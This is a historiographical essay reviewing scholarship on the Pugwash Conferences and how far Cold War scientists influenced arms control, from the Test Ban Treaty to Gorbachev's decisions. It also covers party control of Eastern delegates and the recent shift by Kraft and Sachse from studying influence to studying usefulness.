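Adler's and Evangelista's accounts are largely compatible but differ in emphasis. For Adler, the decisive step came when Washington chose the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation. On that view, Pugwash was one way of conveying an idea that would also have reached Soviet leaders through diplomats. Evangelista's case depends on a stronger claim, that Soviet leaders were more willing to believe the idea when their own scientists vouched for it. That is plausible, since an argument for restraint sounds self-serving when it comes from an adversary's defence secretary.

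The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig studied the same channel. The title of Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, names the bilateral study group alongside Pugwash, and the subtitle of the German edition, *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (1996), calls the episode a political success story for natural scientists. His more guarded 1998 article still described the scientists as "icebreakers" during the Cold War and the Vietnam War. The difference between the two forums affects who gets the credit, because much of the persuasion took place in small meetings outside the annual conferences. Pugwash can fairly claim some credit for these meetings, since it had introduced the participants, but a large conference alone would probably not have achieved the same thing.

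### The Test Ban Treaty

The archives show more clearly that Pugwash scientists had access to the top of the Soviet party apparatus than that they influenced the Test Ban Treaty. On 5 January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, proposing a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official test ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy and the geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov then asked the Central Committee to let them send a delegation. The party's Secretariat had the matter on its agenda on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter. Evangelista found these papers in the former Central Committee archive.

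Their subject was how to detect secret tests, but the 1963 treaty did not depend on settling that question. Von Hippel explains that the two sides could not agree on a system for monitoring underground explosions, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

John Krige, in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, suggests instead tracing how Pugwash's emphasis on radioactive fallout affected the drafting and signing of the treaty. He notes that even the State Department's short history links the treaty's origins to public concern about fallout. The treaty's terms fit his suggestion, since they banned the tests that spread most fallout and allowed the rest. This influence would be indirect, through public opinion, which many other campaigners were also trying to shape.

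### Gorbachev and his advisers

The strongest claims for Pugwash's influence concern the 1980s. The historian Rubinson (2019) shares the usual doubts about the evidence in *Pugwash literature review*, the survey that Karnofsky summarised. But a passage Karnofsky quotes from it suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in that decade. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views on nuclear weapons, especially through two advisers, the political scientist Georgi Arbatov and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Arbatov had attended the December 1967 meeting in Moscow. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, goes further, on Rubinson's reading, and holds that the wider movement heavily influenced Gorbachev, who would probably not have become so transformative a leader without it.

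Missile defence is again the best-documented example. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a programme to defend the United States against missiles. Von Hippel (2013) reports in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that puzzled Soviet scientists wrote to ask American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about such defences. Velikhov's committee of scientists then worked out how to defeat a space-based system with much cheaper countermeasures. In his 1989 account, von Hippel credits this work with helping to persuade Gorbachev to choose an "asymmetric response" rather than build a Soviet equivalent.

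The same account illustrates the paradox of state strength. In early 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked permission to put earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site, to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. The Soviet Foreign Ministry found the plan unacceptable, so the Americans tried the Academy of Sciences instead. Velikhov arranged a workshop in May, and within two months seismologists were taking data in Kazakhstan. Unofficial contact had quickly changed what the Soviet state allowed. But the Americans involved were working through organisations other than Pugwash, so the episode supports Evangelista's general theory better than it supports a claim for Pugwash.

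Many American conservatives argue instead that Reagan's arms build-up forced a bankrupt Soviet Union to give in. Reviewing Evangelista's book in *Physics Today* in 2001, the Stanford radiologist Herbert Abrams dismissed this as mythology and praised the book for making a powerful case against it. The order of events also fits the conservative account poorly. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Gorbachev withdrew far-reaching offers because Reagan would not limit Star Wars. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov then argued publicly that the programme would never amount to much and that Gorbachev should go ahead with cuts regardless. Two weeks later the leadership endorsed that view, as *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* in *Physics Today* recounts. Moscow made the concession after it had stopped treating Star Wars as an obstacle. Sakharov may not have caused the change, though.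 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists had made a similar argument in Moscow in April 1985, apparently without effect.

A stronger challenge to Evangelista's case gives Reagan less credit. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), two international relations scholars, cite *Unarmed Forces* among the works that explain the end of the Cold War through ideas, but they argue for material causes. In their view, a state in economic decline has to cut its commitments whoever advises it, and its leaders will look for ideas that justify the cuts. Evangelista himself lists the cost of the arms race among the factors that favoured Soviet restraint.

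Economic pressure can explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on his army, but it does little to explain which forces he would cut. West European researchers had developed the idea of "non-offensive defence" at a series of Pugwash workshops. Under this idea, each side would first give up the weapons most useful for invasion, such as tanks. The researchers presented it to Gorbachev's advisers in Moscow in February 1987 and were later invited to explain it to him in a letter, which they did. In late 1988 he decided to eliminate 5,000 tanks from Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, about half the tanks there, and another 5,000 from the western Soviet Union. Von Hippel, who wrote the letter with three others, thinks it and the earlier discussions "probably helped" to provide the intellectual basis for the decision.

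## Kraft and Sachse's case for studying more than influence

In May 2012 historians met at the University of Vienna for a workshop called "Writing Pugwash Histories", where Evangelista gave a keynote lecture. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, he recalls wondering whether he had been writing Pugwash history all his life without knowing it. He had studied Pugwash as one of several groups that might have changed Soviet policy, whereas the organisers wanted to make it a subject in its own right.

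The project produced two collections. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse edited the first, a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cold War Studies* with articles on Austria, Britain, China, Czechoslovakia, Japan and West Germany. The second, Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), covers four of those countries again, along with East Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. The subject was still contentious, and the journal's editor spent a third of his introductory note attacking the goal of a world without nuclear weapons as "deeply misguided".

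Most of the authors worked in the archives of a particular country. Kraft and Sachse defend this approach partly on practical grounds, since archives are national, and partly because each scientist's route to the conferences depended on his own state. They hoped that others would later compare the cases.

Most of the 2020 book covers 1955 to 1965, a period that includes the Test Ban Treaty but ends seven years before the ABM Treaty, so the book can neither confirm nor refute Evangelista's best-documented case. It is much more informative about the people who would have had to take ideas home from the conferences and how free they were to change their minds.

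### Instructions from home

Gordon Barrett found that the Communist Party controlled China's participation in Pugwash very closely. His 2018 article, *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, draws on newly available Chinese archives to show that high-ranking Party officials helped choose the delegates, shape their message and set their objectives. The delegates were to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and display solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 officials also saw a chance to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations, so the officials' interest is good evidence of what a government thought Pugwash could offer, whether or not the channel ever opened.

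Party officials cared far more about a delegate's political suitability than his scientific knowledge, and they questioned delegates on their return. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan was judged suitable and attended four conferences between 1957 and 1960. Evangelista writes that China then sent no delegates until 1985, but John Krige, one of the reviewers in the forum, dates the end of its participation to 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. Zhou kept in touch with his foreign colleagues and sometimes acted as a go-between. In the closing commentary to Kraft and Sachse's book, Evangelista reports Barrett's view that Pugwash helped to avoid or resolve conflicts involving China even while no Chinese scientists were attending, but Evangelista names no particular conflict.

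Barrett has since written a book on Chinese science diplomacy. Its chapter *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022) discusses the first conferences again, with the scientists' own agency as a theme. According to a review, *Gordon Barrett, China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, the book corrects the belief that the early People's Republic was almost entirely cut off from the world.

Czechoslovak scientists in Pugwash answered to the Soviet government as well as their own. Doubravka Olšáková found that Soviet authorities used the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed campaigning body, to control who went to meetings and judge whether the topics were suitable. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak group begged Pugwash's Continuing Committee not to discuss the invasion at a meeting in 1969. The committee refused, and the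 group's participation ended bitterly.

Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) examines the Soviet side, using the records of the Soviet Pugwash group and its members' personal papers. Before a conference, the Academy's leaders usually issued directives telling participants to push the party line and show full support for Khrushchev's foreign policy. Party control had begun before Pugwash existed. When Russell sent the physicist Skobeltsyn a draft of his manifesto in 1955, the party leadership approved Skobeltsyn's cautious reply. Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, had been a party member since 1932 and sometimes reported on his travels directly to Khrushchev.

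Lüscher nevertheless thinks Pugwash was more to these men than another outlet for propaganda. It let them meet foreign colleagues, and he argues that they could be loyal to both the party and other scientists, if sometimes uneasily. In their reports to Moscow they stressed the points on which Pugwash agreed with the party. Lüscher calls this "speaking bolshevik", the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for using approved language to show loyalty.

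Delegates' reports in the Soviet archives are hard to use as a measure of influence. A delegate whom an American had persuaded would have reported that the conference had gone well for Soviet policy, and so would one who had merely recited his instructions. The 1972 report that Evangelista found so valuable is a document of this kind.

### Was Pugwash a front organisation?

In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis that, in Evangelista's words, described Pugwash as "a dangerous communist front". He calls this a smear and notes that the label was still attached to Pugwash when it won the Nobel Prize. Soviet hard-liners, by contrast, accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

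Archival evidence partly supports the Senate staff's view. Soviet delegates did go to conferences with orders. Olšáková argues that Moscow came to prefer Pugwash to other bodies for promoting its peace proposals, and Lüscher found that some of Pugwash's positions on disarmament were close to Soviet propaganda. The Soviet press presented the conferences as an association of scientists who more or less shared the party's programme.

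But a Soviet front organisation would have had to serve Soviet interests, and Pugwash often did not. Scientists from communist states were a minority on its Continuing Committee, with one of the five seats at first and three of nine after 1958. The committee refused to help with the Soviet disarmament congress in 1960, and it insisted on discussing the invasion of Czechoslovakia. According to Topchiev's notes of a meeting with Russell in Wales in October 1956, Russell told him that the planned conference would pass resolutions only unanimously and would leave out disputed political questions. Under the unanimity rule, neither side could use the conference to endorse a position the other rejected. Western leaders of Pugwash were also careful with the word "peace", because in the West it sounded like Soviet propaganda.

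Evangelista's own research also counts against the charge that Pugwash was a Soviet front. He found that in the early years the Soviet Foreign Ministry much preferred openly communist-friendly organisations. Khrushchev eventually overruled the ministry after corresponding with the American physicist Leo Szilard, whose arguments for the meetings persuaded him. Soviet officials would hardly have needed Szilard to persuade Khrushchev if they had already controlled Pugwash.

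The Senate staff were therefore wrong about Pugwash as a whole, though many of its Eastern delegates were under the kind of control they suspected. They mistakenly treated agreement with Moscow on a test ban as a sign of obedience, when many people with no Soviet connection also wanted a ban.

### Why control did not make the meetings useless

Government control makes delegates harder to persuade, and makes it harder to document that anyone persuaded them. But it also helps ideas reach people with power, because a scientist whom the party trusted enough to send abroad could report to those people when he returned. Kraft and Sachse connect this with Evangelista's paradox of state strength. They write that Pugwash's Western leaders knew their Soviet colleagues were under orders and accepted it, because those colleagues offered insight into the Kremlin and perhaps a way to reach it.

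Rotblat and Rabinowitch, by contrast, could criticise their governments as they liked, but officials distrusted them, so they relied on better-connected colleagues to get a hearing. Participants who could speak freely at the early meetings often had little access to officials. Kraft and colleagues conclude that Pugwash's influence depended on governments sending their own scientists and advisers to the meetings, since its ideas had to reach officials.

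One drawback was that people whom governments did not trust were usually missing. Andrei Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982, as the Soviet state increasingly persecuted him. The second letter missed the anniversary meeting in Canada it was meant for and reached the West only months later. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a recent conference paper, presents the letters as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of Pugwash's East-West dialogue. But if Pugwash had insisted on hearing from scientists like Sakharov, it might have lost the ones Moscow was willing to send.

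Interference could also have effects that no government wanted. In 1962 NATO countries' travel restrictions kept East German scientists away from the London conference. According to Evangelista's summary of Kraft's chapter on the two Germanies, this led the West German Gerd Burkhardt and the East German Max Steenbeck to write to each other instead. Their letters contributed to a Pugwash study group on European security, which discussed plans to remove nuclear weapons from central Europe.

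### Were Western delegates any freer?

In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, Krige objects that Barrett treats China as a special case. He points out that other participants also had national strategies, and that possessing nuclear weapons did not rule out taking part. He also thinks Barrett assumes without evidence that the other delegates were fooled. He finds the article's hostility to China "jarring" in a collection about an organisation that tried to keep talking to everyone.

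Krige notes that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, could rely on the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to put forward his country's interests at Pugwash, and that Hans Thirring represented Austria at the International Atomic Energy Agency one day and attended a Pugwash conference in a "personal" capacity the next. Krige also argues that Jerome Wiesner needed no briefing because he could be counted on to express the views under discussion in Washington.

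Paul Rubinson's chapter in the 2020 book shows how Pugwash came under pressure in the United States. Suspicions that it had communist sympathies made American foundations wary of funding it. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, declined to arrange the usual presidential greeting to the annual conference, and senior American participants took this as a warning. The next year the physicist Bernard Feld wrote to Rabinowitch that at the Venice conference he had adopted "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual, because he felt many people in Washington were treating it as a test.

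Feld's letter is better evidence of a government influencing Pugwash than most historians have found of Pugwash influencing a government. It has a named person, a date, a change of behaviour and a stated reason. In her review of the special issue, Lodovica Clavarino makes the more general point that in the Chinese case the scientists had an impact on the regime and the regime had an impact on them.

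Still, Krige's comparison has limits. Bundy could withhold a greeting, and the State Department at one point forbade some government advisers to pursue talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, but neither could choose the American delegation or punish a professor who ignored them the way Beijing or Moscow could. His argument matters more for the question of where ideas originated. If Wiesner said at Pugwash roughly what officials were saying in Washington, then a Soviet scientist who came round to his view was accepting an idea that already had support in the American government, and Pugwash may have made that idea easier to believe without changing it.

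### The Japanese objection

People close to governments came to dominate the meetings and brought their governments' assumptions with them. Akira Kurosaki's article in the 2018 issue is about physicists in the Japanese Pugwash group who objected. They wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and rejected the theory of deterrence altogether, while the American and Soviet delegates of the 1960s took deterrence as the starting point for arms control. Some of the Japanese physicists thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which had brought the Pugwash scientists together. Critics in Japan complained that the "balance of terror" had become an "axiom of peace".

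As a correction, Evangelista adds that the Soviet participants did not accept deterrence at first either, which makes Kurosaki's case more awkward for Pugwash. Evangelista counts their conversion to deterrence as Pugwash's best claim to influence, but for the Japanese critics it was a step away from Pugwash's founding purpose. They could have agreed with every fact in *Unarmed Forces* and still thought the result a failure.

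Pugwash's success is also hard to measure because a historian who looks for proposals that governments adopted will mostly find ones that suited governments, such as limits on testing or on missile defence. By that measure, the abolitionists' arguments look unimportant because no nuclear power acted on them, but Kurosaki's approach at least includes them in the history.

### Usefulness instead of influence

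After earlier making cautious claims of indirect, and possibly direct, influence, Kraft and Sachse proposed in their 2020 introduction to "move away from the preoccupation with influence narrowly defined". They were following the historian Claudia Kemper, who had met the same problem in her work on an international organisation of physicians against nuclear war. They argued that Pugwash is interesting for what it meant to those involved and as a place where science met politics.

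This wider view produces some findings that a search for influence, such as a test of whether Pugwash changed a treaty, would miss. Pugwash's leaders often said that scientists shared a common language and could set aside their national loyalties at meetings. Kraft and Sachse show that the leaders mostly knew this was untrue. Delegates postured along national lines, especially in a crisis. But the two historians think these "myths" were indispensable because they attracted scientists to the meetings, gave them a reason to keep coming back after quarrels, and made Pugwash look trustworthy to officials.

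They are less convincing when they propose a substitute measure, Pugwash's longevity, which they say "provides an important barometer of its usefulness" in the politics of nuclear weapons. The argument has some merit, since Pugwash could not have gone on for decades if nobody had valued it. It had little money and many enemies, and in the 1960s the science academy of each host country usually paid for the annual conference.

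Yet an organisation can last for many reasons without changing policy. China used Pugwash to improve its image. Elisabeth Röhrlich showed in the special issue that Austrian backing for the conferences of 1958 and 1959 fitted the government's plan to make Vienna a centre of international nuclear affairs. Other governments may have valued the chance to gather intelligence. All of them could get what they wanted without taking advice about weapons. The World Peace Council has also outlived the Soviet Union, but few people would infer from this that it was a useful forum for arms control.

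Organisations also survive by finding new work. Christiansen and Simonen write that Pugwash turned increasingly to conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia after 2002, while some older members complained that East-West arms control had lost its priority. Its survival into the 2020s is therefore weak evidence of how useful it was to the superpowers in the 1960s.

A better sign is the arrival of government advisers at the conferences from about 1960, which Kraft and Sachse themselves describe. Officials are busy, so their attendance suggests that they found the conferences useful, and it can be dated. Historians could compare attendance between countries and periods, and see whether it rose before negotiations or only after them. That would measure Pugwash's usefulness as a channel fairly well, but it would not show whether anything that passed through the channel changed a decision.

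Kraft and Sachse still think influence is important to study where the sources allow. They point to work by Julian Perry Robinson and Martin Kaplan suggesting that Pugwash helped efforts to ban chemical and biological weapons. Kaplan became secretary general of Pugwash in 1976, so this evidence needs the same care as Rotblat's.

### What the reviewers wanted

Evangelista was the most direct about what the new approach leaves out. In his commentary to the 2020 book, he admires the archival work but finds many of the chapters "curiously devoid" of discussion of Pugwash's impact, though fear of nuclear war was the reason it existed. He notes a few exceptions, such as Sachse's discussion of whether a test ban might have come sooner if the Moscow conference had met in April 1960 as planned. Evangelista's complaint is fair, because influencing governments was one of the founders' aims. Historians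 can decline to measure that influence, but they should not treat the question as one that outsiders imposed.

Clavarino was more forgiving about the 2018 issue. She thought the authors had chosen, "perhaps wisely", not to address impact fully. She valued the collection as the first scholarly attempt to study Pugwash by people who were not necessarily activists or participants. But she found the articles somewhat disconnected and hoped that someone would one day write a documented history of the whole organisation.

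Krige also complained that the articles overlapped and that their authors did not engage with one another. He wanted more thought about the line between science and politics, which he believed Pugwash had erased in practice. By 1964 delegates were debating Germany's borders and a non-aggression treaty between the two alliances, subjects on which physicists had no special expertise. He also disliked calling only the critics of nuclear weapons "socially responsible", since many of the scientists who built the weapons believed that they too were preventing war.

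Krige most regretted the lack of coverage of France, which had tested a bomb in 1960 and had many left-wing nuclear scientists. He thought no French scientist had served on the Continuing Committee, but Kraft and Sachse name one, Herbert Marcovich. The gap matters more than Krige suggested. Christiansen and Simonen recount that a small Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967 produced a proposal to halt the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and messages passed between Hanoi and Washington through them and Henry Kissinger. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later credited these contacts with laying the groundwork for the later Paris negotiations. He went on to attend Pugwash meetings often, so he was not a detached witness, but this is a rare case in which a senior official named a Pugwash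 initiative and its result. It falls outside both the countries and the decade that the two collections mostly cover.

Kraft and Sachse also call for research on Pugwash in the global South and on relations between the Continuing Committee and the national groups. They ask whether arms control treaties weakened Pugwash by making its purpose seem less urgent. Christiansen and Simonen quote Kraft and Sachse's admission that historians only partially understand how Pugwash worked across borders, and add that scholars have barely studied the years since the Cold War.

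Their book begins to fill that last gap, using 36 interviews and Pugwash's internal papers. In one respect it returns to the situation that Clavarino thought historians had left behind, because Christiansen works for the Pugwash secretariat and Simonen sits on its council, as they openly state. They had access that an outsider would probably not get, and they attended some of the meetings they describe. They call the question of whether Pugwash affected the official processes in their cases "quite subjective" and leave any evaluation to their final chapter.
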